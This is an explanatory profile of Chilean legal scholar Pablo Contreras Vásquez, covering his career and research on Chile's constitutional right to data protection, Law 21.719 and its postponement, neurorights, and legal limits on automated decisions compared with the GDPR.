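# Pablo Contreras Vásquez: career and work on constitutional law, data protection and automated decisions in Chile

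## Who is Pablo Contreras Vásquez, and what legal setting does he work in?

Pablo Contreras Vásquez is a Chilean legal scholar who works on constitutional law and the protection of personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable person, whether or not it is intimate. By late 2025 he directed the doctorate in law at Universidad Central de Chile. Since 2023 he has also led or joined research on automated decisions, which are decisions about a person that a computer system produces wholly or partly. Chile has been rewriting its data-protection law over the same years, and several of his recent articles interpret a statute that no authority has yet been able to enforce.

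### Training, posts and public roles

The earliest career step listed in his author notes and university profile is an SJD (the research doctorate of American law schools) from Northwestern University in the United States. They do not list a master's degree or give the place of his first law degree, the year of his doctorate, or the date he changed university.

In *El derecho a la protección de datos personales* (Contreras, 2020), Contreras signed as professor of constitutional law and director of the Centre for Regulation and Consumption at Universidad Autónoma de Chile. In *Intervención, supervisión y control humano en las decisiones automatizadas* (Azuaje Pirela, Coddou Mc Manus et al., 2025), an article he co-wrote, he signed as director of the law doctorate at Universidad Central de Chile. He therefore moved between 2020 and December 2025. His Universidad Central profile lists projects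 from April 2023 onwards, but that doesn't settle the date, since such profiles can include work that began elsewhere.

*Privacidad y protección de los datos personales*, a 230-page book by Contreras Vásquez, Bordachar Benoit and Ortiz Mesías, addresses the difficulty lawyers have in reconciling privacy with free expression, honour and access to public information. The publisher's undated sheet for the book lists Contreras Vásquez as associate professor and researcher at Universidad Central, an intermediate post in his career.

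Pablo Contreras is a common name in Chile, so the name alone does not tie these texts to one man. The 2025 author note gives an ORCID number, 0000-0002-1131-182X, which identifies an individual researcher across publications. The Northwestern doctorate and a known employer link the 2020 article and the book to him.

His author notes and profile list no advisory, governmental or parliamentary post, but he seems to have spoken once before an official body. In June 2025 the Ministry General Secretariat of the Presidency set up a commission to advise on putting the new data-protection statute into practice. The commission heard twenty-minute presentations from guests from companies, public bodies and universities. The Comisión Asesora Ministerial's *Cuarto informe de la Comisión de Implementación* (2026) lists "Prof. Pablo Contreras" as a guest on 13 November 2025, on the topic of how to interpret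 norms that rank below a statute, such as regulations.

The Comisión Asesora Ministerial's *Acta vigesimosegunda sesión* (2025) records an exchange about the administrative norms that regulate data processing inside the state. Contreras held that the legal basis (the ground on which a body may lawfully process data) is the statute itself, even when lower norms add detail. Whether the processing is lawful then depends on how the body applies the statutory rules. He added that the legal bases for sensitive data were still open to debate.

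The guest list gives no university for him. He is very probably the same person, but the match rests only on his name and the subject, which is close to that of a chapter he published alone in 2025 on the new statute's legal bases. He was a guest of the commission, not a member.

### Grants and doctoral supervision

His earliest documented grant came from Fondecyt, Chile's national fund for scientific research, under its programme for early-career researchers. The project treated informational self-determination as a limit on access to public information. Informational self-determination is a person's right to control what others do with data about them, as distinct from the right to keep private life hidden. Contreras acknowledged the grant in his 2020 article but did not give its dates or his formal role. Universidad Central de Chile gives both for the three later projects.

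| Project | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Informational self-determination as a limit on access to public information (Fondecyt 11180218) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Limits on automated decisions in the state administration (Fondecyt 1230895) | Principal investigator | 1 April 2023 to 31 March 2026 |
| Algorithmic transparency in the public sector | Co-investigator | 1 May 2023 to 30 April 2025 |
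| The political dynamics of police reform in Chile | Co-investigator | 1 April 2024 to 31 March 2027 |

Algorithmic transparency means publishing or explaining that an automated system is in use, what data it takes in and how it reaches its results. L. T. Finol Romero led the project on algorithmic transparency. C. A. Fuentes Saavedra leads the one on police reform, the only one of the four grants still running.

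The titles of his projects, read in order, suggest how he came to study automated decisions. His first project concerned citizens' access to state documents, and when another person's control over their own data should limit that access. His two 2023 projects concern when a public body may let a computer decide, and what it must then disclose. Automated systems raise questions about both transparency and data protection, and he was already working on the boundary between the two. This interpretation is based on the titles, not on his own account.

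Much of what readers may take for Contreras's position on automated decisions is joint work. Azuaje Pirela and colleagues acknowledge two further grants, a Chilean one on algorithmic discrimination and a Spanish one on digital justice and gender, but do not say which of the four authors held them. Neither grant appears among the projects on Contreras's profile. One of the four, Pablo Viollier, was co-investigator on the automated-decisions grant and wrote two more articles with Contreras in January 2026, one on the right to an explanation and one on the surveillance of workers. Viollier was then a doctoral student at Universidad Central and the University of Seville.

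Contreras also supervises a doctoral thesis on exceptions and limitations to data-protection rules that would favour the development of AI. Supervising the thesis does not mean he agrees with the student's proposal.

### The old statute and the new one

Chile's older data-protection statute, Law 19.628 on the protection of private life, dates from 28 August 1999, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). It sets conditions for processing personal data and lets people ask to see, correct or delete what a company or public body holds about them. In its *Primer informe de la Comisión de Implementación* (2025), the Comisión Asesora Ministerial credited Chile with being a pioneer in Latin America for passing such a law, but judged that social networks, big data and AI had quickly made it obsolete.

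Enforcement of Law 19.628 was weak from the start. *Ley 21.719 Protección de Datos Personales* (2026), a set of slides from Advantage Austria, the Austrian trade office, notes that the law created no supervisory authority and no administrative sanctions. People with complaints had to go to court, though the sum or annoyance involved was usually too small to justify a lawsuit.

A 2018 constitutional amendment made data protection a fundamental right, but the existing statute, Law 19.628, changed little until Congress passed Law 21.719, which was published on 13 December 2024 (Diario Oficial, *Ley núm. 21.719*, 2024). An official text in the Diario Oficial (2026) describes the new law as modifying Law 19.628 to raise the standard of protection, but according to Advantage Austria, it rewrites almost all of the older law and closely follows the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation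 (GDPR). Lawyers will therefore still cite Law 19.628, though the rules they apply will be mostly new.

The same slides describe a shift "from secrecy to control", in which the law moves from mainly keeping private matters hidden to giving people a say over how their data is used, even when that data is well known, such as an address or a work record. Law 21.719 also regulates automated decisions, in its article 8 bis, and much of Contreras's recent joint work is on this subject.

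### The Agency and the Transparency Council

The largest institutional change is the Personal Data Protection Agency, which Law 21.719 creates to supervise and sanction those who process data. It will supervise public bodies as well as companies. The ministerial commission considered the Agency competent to interpret and apply the statute in every sector, and noted that sector regulators must themselves obey the statute when they handle personal data. The Agency will also decide which countries protect data well enough for Chilean organisations to send it there.

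The commission nonetheless recommended some deference to sector regulators that already have their own data-protection powers, such as those in finance. It is unclear how far the Agency can defer to them and still be the single authority that interprets the law for everyone. The commission suggested working groups and formal cooperation agreements, which largely leaves the Agency to decide in practice how far to defer.

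The commission's list of bodies for the Agency to coordinate with includes the Transparency Council (Consejo para la Transparencia), which oversees access to public information. The work of the two institutions will overlap whenever a public body holds a document containing personal data. A journalist may request the whole document, for example, while the person it describes wants part of it withheld. Contreras's first Fondecyt project dealt with this kind of conflict. The commission heard the Council on 6 November 2025, a week before Contreras's session. It expected the Agency to devote its first three months after installation to internal organisation and basic criteria for interpreting the statute, and advised it to begin coordinating with other bodies from the fourth.

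The commission ran an online consultation from 20 October to 30 November 2025, in which 152 people took part. Most contributions asked for more clarity on particular points of the law and for guidance on carrying it out. Until the Agency issues such guidance, academic commentary like Contreras's offers some interpretation of the law, but there are no official decisions to test it against.

### The postponement of Law 21.719

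Law 21.719 gave organisations about two years to prepare and set 1 December 2026 as its starting date. The Agency should have been running by 1 June 2026 at the latest, according to Marusic (2026) in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*, but it was not. In May the Senate had rejected the first nominees for the Agency's governing council, according to Advantage Austria. By August associations of large companies were calling for a delay, arguing that they could not know how to comply with the law when the body meant to interpret it did not exist.

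The government agreed to seek a delay, and on 1 September a bill entered Congress to move the date to 1 December 2027, according to *Novedades Nueva Ley Protección de Datos Personales*, a note by Flisfisch and Vilches (2026) to their law firm's clients. The bill left the substantive duties unchanged and enlarged the council from three members to five. Its opponents had a reasonable alternative. The former senator Felipe Harboe proposed to the Senate's constitution committee that the law apply in stages, with the substantive rules kept in force, according to the Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). That would have spared people another year under the 1999 regime while the Agency was getting established.

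The Senate chose a single, slightly earlier start date, 15 October 2027, and approved the bill by 33 votes to 6, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027* (2026). Council members will serve six years and cannot serve a second term. To stagger their replacement, two of the first five will serve six years, two four years and one two years.

In November, the Chamber of Deputies approved the bill to postpone the Personal Data Protection Law. By then, the lack of an Agency had become one of the main reasons for the delay, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). The bill was ready to become law, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026), and it provided for appointing the council early so that the Agency could settle its criteria before October 2027.

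As of 5 December 2026, there is no documentation showing whether the President has promulgated the postponement or the Diario Oficial has published it. The original starting date has passed, so Law 21.719 is already in force unless the postponement took effect first. The best indication that it did is indirect. On 2 December the government proposed five council members, the number in the new bill, rather than the three provided for in the 2024 text.

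Those five are only nominees so far. Zecchetto (2026) lists them in *Estos son los cinco consejeros que propuso Kast al Congreso* as Sandra Quijada, Carmen Domínguez, Leonardo Soto, Juan Francisco Galli and Roberto Godoy. Contreras is not among them. The Senate's constitution and economy committees will review the proposal jointly, and two thirds of the senators must then approve it. The Senate rejected the previous nominees in May.

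### The AI bill

A separate bill would regulate AI systems whether or not they process personal data. The government sent it to Congress on 7 May 2024 as Boletín 16821-19, and Congress later merged it with an earlier bill, Boletín 15869-19. The AI bill sorts systems into four levels of risk. It would prohibit those with unacceptable risk, impose duties on the providers and users of high-risk systems, require transparency about limited-risk systems, and impose few requirements on those with no evident risk.

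Azuaje Pirela and colleagues describe Chile's AI bill as partly modelled on the European Union's AI Act. They single out the bill's article 8 for its rules on human oversight, meaning a duty to have a person able to monitor, review or overturn what an automated system decides. A Chilean public body that used AI to decide on benefits could face two sets of rules about the human role, one in Law 21.719 and one in the AI bill. Azuaje Pirela and colleagues argue that Chile still has to fit both into its existing law.

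The bill is now before the Senate. Its proposed enforcer is the Agency, which still has no council.

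## What has he argued about the constitutional right to data protection?

Contreras mainly argues that data protection is a right separate from privacy, and that Chile's constitution has recognised it as such since 2018. He made this argument in his 2020 article, which reconstructs how Congress added the right and what it left unsettled. He relies mainly on the official record of the debates, so many of his claims are about what legislators meant. The article has 15 citations in Scopus, an index of academic journals, according to Universidad Central's research database.

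### The 2018 amendment

Article 19 of the constitution lists the rights guaranteed to everyone. No. 4 on that list protected private life and honour, and most courts and scholars treated data protection as part of private life. In 2018, a constitutional amendment, Law 21.096, explicitly added the protection of personal data to No. 4.

Contreras calls this kind of addition extremely exceptional. Congress had added an entirely new right to the 1980 constitution only once before, when it recognised freedom of artistic creation in 2001. He doesn't count amendments that enlarged an existing right, such as the one that made secondary schooling free and compulsory.

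Five senators led by Felipe Harboe proposed the amendment in 2014. Chile had promised the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, that it would meet its data-protection standards by the end of 2011, but had not. The senators also cited a 1981 Council of Europe treaty and the European Union's 1995 directive on personal data. Contreras found that only three speakers mentioned the GDPR, even though the Union had adopted it two years before the amendment passed.

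The text became shorter as it moved through Congress:

| Version | Powers it gave the individual | When others could process the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 proposal | To correct, complete or cancel data that were wrong or affected the person's rights, and to object to processing | Only under a statute or with the person's express consent |
| Text the Senate first approved | To see the data, and to correct, complete or cancel them if they were wrong or affected the person's rights | As a statute provides |
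| The President's replacement, later enacted almost word for word | None listed | As a statute provides |

### Privacy and control over data

The senators took their main distinction, between privacy and data protection, from ruling 292/2000 of the Spanish Constitutional Court, and Contreras builds on it. Privacy lets people keep others out of the part of their personal and family life they want to keep to themselves, while data protection gives them control over what others do with information about them. Data protection covers any personal data, intimate or not, if someone else's knowledge or use of it could affect the person's rights. It also creates duties for others, who may have to ask for consent, explain what they will do with the data, and let the person see, correct or cancel the data.

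He gives the example of a telephone directory. The names, addresses and numbers in it are public, and Law 19.628 lets others process them without consent. A company that copies them may still have to keep to the directory's original purpose, but that legal question has little to do with private life. Similarly, a customer who gave a company data under a contract can later withdraw consent or ask for the data to be deleted, even if the company did nothing wrong.

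Contreras grounds this control in the free development of personality, the idea behind the German Constitutional Court's rulings on census data. The state must treat people as capable of planning their own lives, including deciding how others use information about them.

The legislators were less consistent. Some called privacy the "mother right" of data protection. Harboe defended the new right as independent at one point and derived it from intimacy at another. The proposal itself put the right in No. 4 on the ground that it derived from intimacy. Contreras replies that a right's place in the text does not make it dependent on the right beside it, since the constitution protects life and physical integrity in a single sentence and they remain two rights. His reply answers the argument from placement, but it answers the sponsors' statements less well, because elsewhere in the article he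 relies on the legislators' stated intentions to fill gaps in the text.

### Did the right need constitutional rank?

The first of the three dilemmas Contreras examines is whether Congress needed to amend the constitution. A deputy named Celis called the project "celestial music" that would not protect anyone's data, and wanted a comprehensive statute instead. Another deputy, Carlos Kuschel, thought No. 4 already covered the matter. Their objections had some merit, since the Constitutional Court had already found informational self-determination in the clause on private life.

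Contreras draws three answers from the debates. The first is Harboe's political argument that the amendment would serve as an "umbrella" for the reform of Law 19.628 and make that reform more urgent. The second, to which Contreras gives more technical weight, is that an express right would stop courts from confusing data protection with privacy or property. The third is that once the right was in No. 4, people could defend it through the *recurso de protección*, a fast constitutional action against infringements of certain rights. One senator tried to exclude the new right from that action, but the Senate rejected the attempt.

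Later events partly support Celis's view, since the 1999 rules stayed mostly in place for another six years. The reform bill was already in Congress when the amendment passed, so it is hard to tell how much the "umbrella" sped up the reform.

### How much detail belongs in the constitution?

The second dilemma was whether to list the main powers over personal data, which lawyers call the ARCO rights, after the Spanish initials for access, rectification, cancellation and opposition (objecting to processing).

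Claudio Magliona, a law professor who was also Google's lawyer in Chile, warned senators that too much detail would make the text rigid. He also advised them to drop the reference to consent, because the concept had changed over time. The Senate committee did so but kept a list of powers. In the second stage, the President proposed a text with no list, and Harboe changed his mind and supported it. He argued that a constitution should be stable and that the list was already out of date because it omitted portability, the right to take one's data from one provider to another.

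Contreras finds this reasoning poor. Naming some powers doesn't stop a later statute from adding others, and if portability was the only example of an omission, Congress could have added it. He points to the constitution's rule against self-incrimination, which names the relatives whom nobody has to testify against and lets the legislator add more. A statute could therefore extend it to civil partners, even though civil partnership did not exist when the constitution was written. He also thinks a constitution can use terms that don't depend on a particular technology, as the clause protecting private communications does.

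The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights offered a model for a fuller text. Manuel Núñez, another law professor, told the deputies that it sets a minimum content for data protection. The Charter requires fair processing for specific purposes, guarantees people the right to see and correct their data, and puts an independent authority in charge of compliance. Chile's enacted clause includes none of these provisions.

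### Do people own their data?

The third dilemma was whether people own their personal data or have some other right over them. In 2018 twelve deputies proposed that the constitution guarantee people ownership of their personal data. One of them, Fuenzalida, argued that the data people give to banks are goods that can be traded like other goods.

Deputy Hirsch answered that the relationship was one of *titularidad*, or entitlement. An entitled person holds rights over the data but can't transfer that position, whereas an owner can sell them. Another deputy asked whether the state could expropriate personal data if they were property. Harboe and the invited experts backed Hirsch, and the committee rejected the proposal.

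Contreras agrees with the committee. Ownership is hard to reconcile with a power to withdraw consent, since a seller can't normally demand a thing back, while a person who hands over data can still exercise rights against whoever holds the data. He treats other legislators' remarks that people "own" their data as a rhetorical way of referring to control.

Contreras opposes the view, published by Raúl Bertelsen in 2001, that whoever compiles a database owns it and can lose it only through expropriation. He objects that Bertelsen replaces the question of whether people own their data with the question of whether the company holding the data does. He concludes that the 2018 reform has superseded Bertelsen's view. This may go too far. The committee rejected the proposal to make individuals the owners, but that doesn't settle what rights a company has in the database as a commercial asset. Contreras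 himself accepts that a database can be a commercial asset, and a company could own one and still owe duties to everyone listed in it.

### What the legislator may not take away

Contreras thinks Congress could not abolish the ARCO rights altogether, even though the enacted clause leaves the "form and conditions" of protection to statute. Congress removed the list of these rights to keep the constitution from becoming outdated, and nobody in the debates denied that they belonged to the right to data protection. They could therefore form part of its essential core, which article 19 No. 26 protects against the legislator. A statute could add powers such as portability, but it would have to respect the existing ones.

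He words this cautiously, and the argument is stronger for some of the four powers than for others. The text the Senate first approved included access, rectification and cancellation. It left out opposition, the right to object, which had been in the 2014 proposal. When the committee spelled out the initials, it replaced opposition with the power to complete one's data. A judge who relied on the legislative history, as Contreras does, would therefore find less support for protecting the right to object.

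### Courts, habeas data and a specialised authority

The second remaining challenge Contreras identifies is enforcement. Law 19.628 already let people go to court to see or correct their data, through a claim called habeas data. In 2016 the Chamber of Deputies judged this claim too costly and slow, and many legislators hoped the *recurso de protección* would work better.

Gloria de la Fuente, a member of the Transparency Council, had doubts about the constitutional action because people can file it without a lawyer but need one to argue it. The ruling also settles only their own case, while an authority can solve a problem for everyone at once. Magliona also preferred a specialised administrative body. Contreras considers these concerns valid and adds that Congress would have to decide how the constitutional action and habeas data fit together. He found broad political agreement that the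 authority should be independent of the government.

There was less agreement on which body should oversee data protection. By the time he finished the article, a Senate committee had chosen the Transparency Council, which would have added data protection to its name. The Council wanted the role and argued that a separate agency would cost more, take longer to set up, conflict with the Council's existing powers over personal data in the public sector, and possibly affect the system of access to public information (Consejo para la Transparencia, 2020). Congress nevertheless chose a separate agency in Law 21.719.

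Contreras returned to the problem in *Un sistema fragmentado* (Contreras, Trigo and Ortiz, 2022), which studied how the public and private sectors protected personal data while Chile still had no data protection authority. It concluded that some protection existed, but that it came from sector bodies with partial powers and depended on each body's agenda. Contreras signed the article as associate professor at Universidad Central, so he had left Universidad Autónoma by mid-2022. The article came out of another Fondecyt grant, on which he was co-investigator.

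### When transparency and data protection collide

A 2011 Constitutional Court case involved a conflict between a person's control over data and the public's right to know. Chile's law on access to public information, Law 20.285, requires state companies to publish what each director and senior manager earned in the year. The case concerned executives of the state television channel. The challengers asked the court not to apply that rule, arguing that the information was confidential and that publishing it violated their right to privacy under No. 4.

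According to Contreras, the court accepted that No. 4 gave people control over their data. They had the right to know which files held information about them, why, and who was responsible for those files, and to have the data updated, corrected or cancelled. The court still ruled for publication, because the public interest in knowing what the channel's senior officials earned outweighed that control.

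The case fits his distinction well. An executive's salary is personal data whether or not it is intimate, so the executive can invoke the right without proving that pay is a private matter. But the distinction doesn't decide who should win, which still requires the difficult work of weighing one interest against the other. The distinction probably makes such conflicts more common, because almost any state document that names someone now engages a constitutional right.

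Rajevic (2011), cited in the 2014 proposal, described such frictions between the two sets of rules and how the Transparency Council had been resolving them. In his title, he calls the weighing "inevitable and desirable".

According to its title, Contreras's first Fondecyt project was meant to develop an "adequate theoretical framework" for these cases. The 2020 article does only the first part of that work, separating control over data from privacy. It expressly leaves the right's limits to future research, so it offers no rule for deciding when data protection should override a request for documents.

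A decade earlier, Contreras (2010) had written about the other side of the conflict in *Transparencia y leyes secretas en Chile*, which deals with transparency and Chile's secret laws.

### The "myth" of neurorights

In October 2021 Congress amended article 19 again, this time to deal with neurotechnology. The new sentence in No. 1 requires science and technology to serve people, and requires the legislature to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Supporters call this a neuroright, one of a group of proposed rights over the brain and brain data.

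Contreras does not think it creates a right. He reads it as a guideline for technological development and an instruction to the legislator. If he is correct, the number of wholly new rights added to the 1980 constitution is still two.

He had already commented on the original proposals at Universidad Autónoma, as one of eleven researchers. Barcia Lehmann, Bedecarratz Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *¿Cómo avanzar en los nuevos neuroderechos y en su regulación?*, welcomed the proposals overall but asked for a clearer definition of what the new rights would contain. According to one unsigned section, the constitution and the Constitutional Court's case law already covered most of the proposed content. His later view is harsher than the group's, but the text had changed in the meantime. The original proposal barred anyone from interfering with a person's mental integrity without consent, and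 the enacted sentence does not.

The Supreme Court first invoked the clause on 9 August 2023. Guido Girardi, the former senator behind the amendment, had bought Insight, a portable headset that records the brain's electrical activity, and sued its maker, Emotiv, over the handling of his brain data. The court ordered Emotiv to delete the data, and told the public health institute and the customs service to evaluate the device.

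Contreras argues that the neurorights clause was not decisive in the decision, which Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino (2024) describe as a landmark ruling on the right to mental privacy. In his view, the order to delete the data should have rested on the right to data protection, which the court neither invoked nor analysed. The health institute had already told the court that the device needed no authorisation, so he says the order to evaluate it created a power that no statute gives the institute. The court also relied on a law requiring consent for scientific research on human beings, without explaining why processing anonymised data counted as such research.

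The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because a landmark ruling can still have weak reasoning. Contreras has the stronger argument on deletion, since cancelling data is an ordinary data-protection remedy and needs no special right for the brain. The order to evaluate the device is harder to fit under data protection. On that point, he argues that the legislator, if it takes the clause seriously, should consider creating the necessary powers and procedures. *Neuroderechos en Chile* (2026) notes that shoppers can already buy portable devices of this kind, so the need is practical.

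Contreras gave a talk titled "The myth of neurorights in Chile" at a Latin American conference on law and technology held in Santiago on 3 and 4 September 2024, according to the programme from Universidad del Desarrollo (2024).

### Books and later work on the statute

Contreras came to data protection from constitutional law. In 2017 he and Constanza Salgado edited a manual on fundamental rights. His book with Michelle Bordachar and Leonardo Ortiz on privacy and data protection is closer to legal practice. Chile had no supervisory authority, so the meaning of Law 19.628 depended heavily on judges and administrative bodies. He and his colleagues brought together specialists to build a more general doctrine from those scattered decisions, although a Chilean judgment binds only the parties to the case.

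He also addressed the problem behind his telephone-directory example. In a paper on a 2022 case involving Chile's Electoral Service, Bordachar and Contreras (2022) warned of the dangers of accepting publicly accessible sources as a legal basis for processing personal data, and criticised the state's lack of supervision. If the right is about control, as his theory holds, then public access to a piece of information isn't enough to justify every use of it.

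His more recent work deals with Law 21.719. His 2025 chapter covers the lawful grounds for processing, which the 2014 proposal was meant to settle in one line that offered two options, a statute or express consent. Judging by its title in the records of Universidad Central de Chile, his article with Viollier on the surveillance of workers applies the new law to video cameras, biometric controls and location tracking.

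## What limits does he see on automated decisions?

Contreras and his co-authors mostly set conditions on automated decisions rather than list decisions that a computer should never make. They want the person affected to be able to find out how a decision was made and respond to it, and they want any reviewer to have the authority and time to change it. They make this case in two articles, one on human oversight (December 2025) and one on the right to an explanation (January 2026).

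### How AI entered his work

In a 2022 chapter on Law 21.431, the Chilean statute on work for delivery and ride-hailing apps, Contreras discussed algorithmic management, in which software assigns jobs, rates workers or sets their pay. In a passage that Azuaje Pirela and colleagues quote, he based the companies' disclosure duties on the right of access to information, as part of informational self-determination, and on workers' right to information for collective bargaining.

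His project on automated decisions by the state followed in April 2023. Its results, which appeared close together, include the two articles and *Transparencia algorítmica y sistema de decisiones automatizadas en salud* (Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana, 2025), a study of an algorithm that the health ministry uses to prioritise waiting lists.

The human-oversight article has four authors and does not show who wrote which part. Two of Contreras's co-authors had already published on the subject. Pablo Viollier had co-written a chapter on human intervention as a safeguard, in a book edited by Michelle Azuaje, and Alberto Coddou had co-written an article on algorithmic discrimination in recruitment. The positions below are therefore the group's, and some may have started with his colleagues.

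### What is human oversight for?

The four authors found no single definition of human intervention, oversight or control, and they don't distinguish sharply between the three terms. Broadly, they think the law brings people into the process to prevent, reduce or correct the system's errors. People can do this beforehand, by making sure the system is properly programmed, or afterwards, by reviewing what it suggests or decides.

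The terms refer to different legal tools, though. Under the GDPR, the affected person can demand "intervention", while "oversight" in the European Union's AI Act is mainly a duty on whoever builds or uses the system, whether or not anyone complains.

One reason to involve a person is accuracy, but the authors accept that machines already do better than people at some tasks, and that an organisation may automate a task to save money even if the machine does it slightly worse. Unusual cases give a stronger reason, because a program works within its instructions and data and so can miss the one fact that should have changed the result.

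Other reasons for limits apply whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. Some decisions may need a human decision-maker because they affect fundamental rights, much as a jury gives a verdict democratic legitimacy. Officials may also owe some empathy to the people they deal with. Automation can make it unclear who is responsible for a decision, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account.

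If legislators justify oversight only as a way to catch errors, a government could remove the human reviewer once the system made fewer errors without one. An argument from dignity for keeping the reviewer would still apply. Azuaje Pirela and colleagues end by asking which decisions should stay in human hands for reasons of dignity, democratic legitimacy or procedural justice, but do not answer the question. This is probably the main gap in their argument, since the answer determines whether a benefits office needs a better reviewer or should not have automated the decision at all.

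### European and Chilean rules compared

The article compares the two legal systems in three areas:

| Area | European Union | Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | GDPR, article 22: a person can demand human intervention in some automated decisions | Law 21.719, article 8 bis: a similar right, plus an express right to an explanation |
| AI systems | AI Act, articles 14 and 26: people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively | AI bill, article 8: trained people must oversee high-risk systems |
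| Platform work | Directive 2024/2831, articles 10 and 11: humans take the most serious decisions and review others | Labour Code, article 152 quinquies D: access to data, but no right to human intervention |

The AI Act gives the most detail on what a person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and recognise automation bias, the tendency to trust a result because a machine produced it. They must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system. For some remote biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

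European scholars disagree about how these duties fit with the GDPR. Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so some argue that a high-risk system with proper human oversight would fall outside it. The person affected would then lose the right to demand human intervention because the law already required human oversight. Others reply that article 22 still determines what kind of oversight a particular decision needs, or that courts should read it broadly. Chile largely avoids this problem because article 8 bis omits the word "solely".

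The gap is widest in platform work. The European directive covers even decisions that an algorithm only supports, and it requires platforms to reply in writing within two weeks when a worker requests a review. Its own weakness is that some of its collective protections cover only people with employee status.

Chile's Law 21.431 gives app workers access to their data within fifteen working days and introduced the right to data portability into Chilean law. It also requires companies to let the authorities examine their algorithms, but it gives workers no right to have a person reconsider a decision. In 2024, Chile's Higher Labour Council, which monitors the statute, reported that the apps seemed to publish their criteria for pay, yet workers could not reproduce the calculations. The council knew of no case in which labour inspectors had gained access to an algorithm's programming. Article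 8 bis should provide some of the missing protection once it applies, because it covers anyone significantly affected by a company's automated decision, including its workers.

### Can a human reviewer be a real check?

European data-protection authorities say that a reviewer under article 22 must have the power to change the result, enough training to assess it, and freedom from pressure inside or outside the organisation. The review must come before the decision takes effect, with enough information, resources and time for each case. Otherwise the organisation can use a token reviewer to make an automated decision look like a human one, which commentators call "computer says yes" syndrome.

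Even a well-placed reviewer may not help much. Azuaje Pirela and colleagues cite research suggesting that people struggle to judge an algorithm's output reliably, so overruling it does not guarantee a better decision. A 2024 study by Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that human oversight may fail to prevent discrimination. Some reviewers trust the system too much, while others distrust it and may introduce their own biases.

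The four authors respond by calling for a more demanding review. In their discussion of work, they argue that a reviewer should restate the decision in terms the worker can understand and check that evidence supports it. The reviewer should assess that evidence separately from the algorithm's logic, or the review becomes circular and the decision stands simply because the algorithm produced it. The reviewer should also compare how the company treated workers in similar situations. Because these checks can fail, the authors also want liability rules and a right to an explanation.

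They warn that oversight could become a "symbolic ritual" unless the law sets clear criteria for reviewers' competence, authority and resources. Such criteria would help a reviewer who has forty seconds per file or no power to change the outcome, but would do less for a trained reviewer who misjudges the output. The evidence they cite supports human review more as a way to hear the person and correct the facts in one file than as quality control for the whole system, which needs separate testing.

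### Article 22 of the GDPR and article 8 bis of Law 21.719

Azuaje Pirela and colleagues describe the two provisions as almost identical in content. In *The right to an explanation in automated decision-making*, Viollier and Contreras (2026) emphasise significant differences in how much human participation exempts a decision from the rule, and in how seriously a decision must affect someone for the rule to apply. Both descriptions are fair, because the provisions have the same structure but Chile's legislators changed a few important words.

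| Question | GDPR | Law 21.719 |
|---|---|---|
| How automated must the decision be? | Based "solely" on automated processing | Based on automated processing |
| How must it affect the person? | Legal effects, or a similarly significant effect | Legal effects, or a significant effect |
| When is it allowed? | If a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | Broadly the same three cases |
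| What can the person then demand? | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision | An explanation, human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a review |
| Where does the right to an explanation come from? | Mainly article 15, on access to one's data | Article 8 bis itself |

Chile's legislators dropped "solely" so that an organisation could not escape the rule by adding a token human. They dropped "similarly" to lower the threshold of harm. They also gave people both a right not to be subject to automated decisions and a right to object to them. According to the four authors, legislators did this to show that the article is a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. This is an odd way to show it, because people normally have to exercise a right to object.

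Removing "solely" makes it unclear how much automation a decision must involve for article 8 bis to apply. The rest of the data-protection law still applies to decisions that involve less. For example, an official who glances at a computer-generated score among twenty other documents may or may not be making a decision "based on" automated processing.

The two rules are closer in practice than their wording suggests, because the European Union's Court of Justice reads article 22 broadly. In the Schufa case of December 2023, a lender had refused a person credit after a credit bureau supplied a low score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the score was decisive in the lender's choice. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a bank employee signs off on the refusal.

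The GDPR's position on explanations took longer to settle. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision reached, but article 22 does not, and a recital creates no right on its own. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to give people meaningful information about the system's logic and expected consequences. That information can be a general description given in advance, which is much less useful to someone who wants to know why the system refused them.

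In February 2025, in the Dun & Bradstreet case, the same court held that article 15 entitles a person to a clear explanation of the procedures and criteria used in the decision about them, sufficient for them to understand and contest the decision.

Article 8 bis of Chile's statute includes the right to an explanation but does not define it. The statute does not specify whether the organisation must explain the system in general or the particular decision, or how technical the explanation should be. Viollier and Contreras say that the right raises serious technical and regulatory difficulties for AI systems, and that the Agency will have to develop criteria for applying it. European case law gives more detail about what the right contains, although Chile's statute states the right more explicitly.

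### An invented case: a refused housing subsidy

In an invented case, Rosa applies to a public body for a housing subsidy. Software combines her tax, pension and household records and gives her a score just below the cut-off. An official approves the day's refusals as a batch without opening any files. The score is wrong because the records still count the income of an adult son who has moved out.

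If the GDPR applied, the public body could argue that the decision was not "solely" automated because an official took it. That argument would probably fail, since the official reviewed nothing and the score determined the result, as it did in Schufa.

Rosa would next face the exception for decisions authorised by law, which a public body is likely to invoke. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not guarantee that these include human intervention, a hearing or a way to contest the decision, so Rosa would need to check. If the score used sensitive data, such as her health records, the body would also need her explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

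She would be better placed to get an explanation. Under article 15, as the court read it in Dun & Bradstreet, she could demand enough detail to understand how the body decided to refuse her. That detail should reveal that it had counted her son's income, and she could then have the record corrected.

Under Law 21.719, the official's batch approval would matter less, because the law also covers decisions that are only partly automated. The public body would still need one of the three grounds, most likely a statute. Even with one, Rosa could demand an explanation, human intervention, a chance to give her side and a review. She could tell the reviewer that her son had left, but the right would help her little unless the reviewer had the power to recalculate the score.

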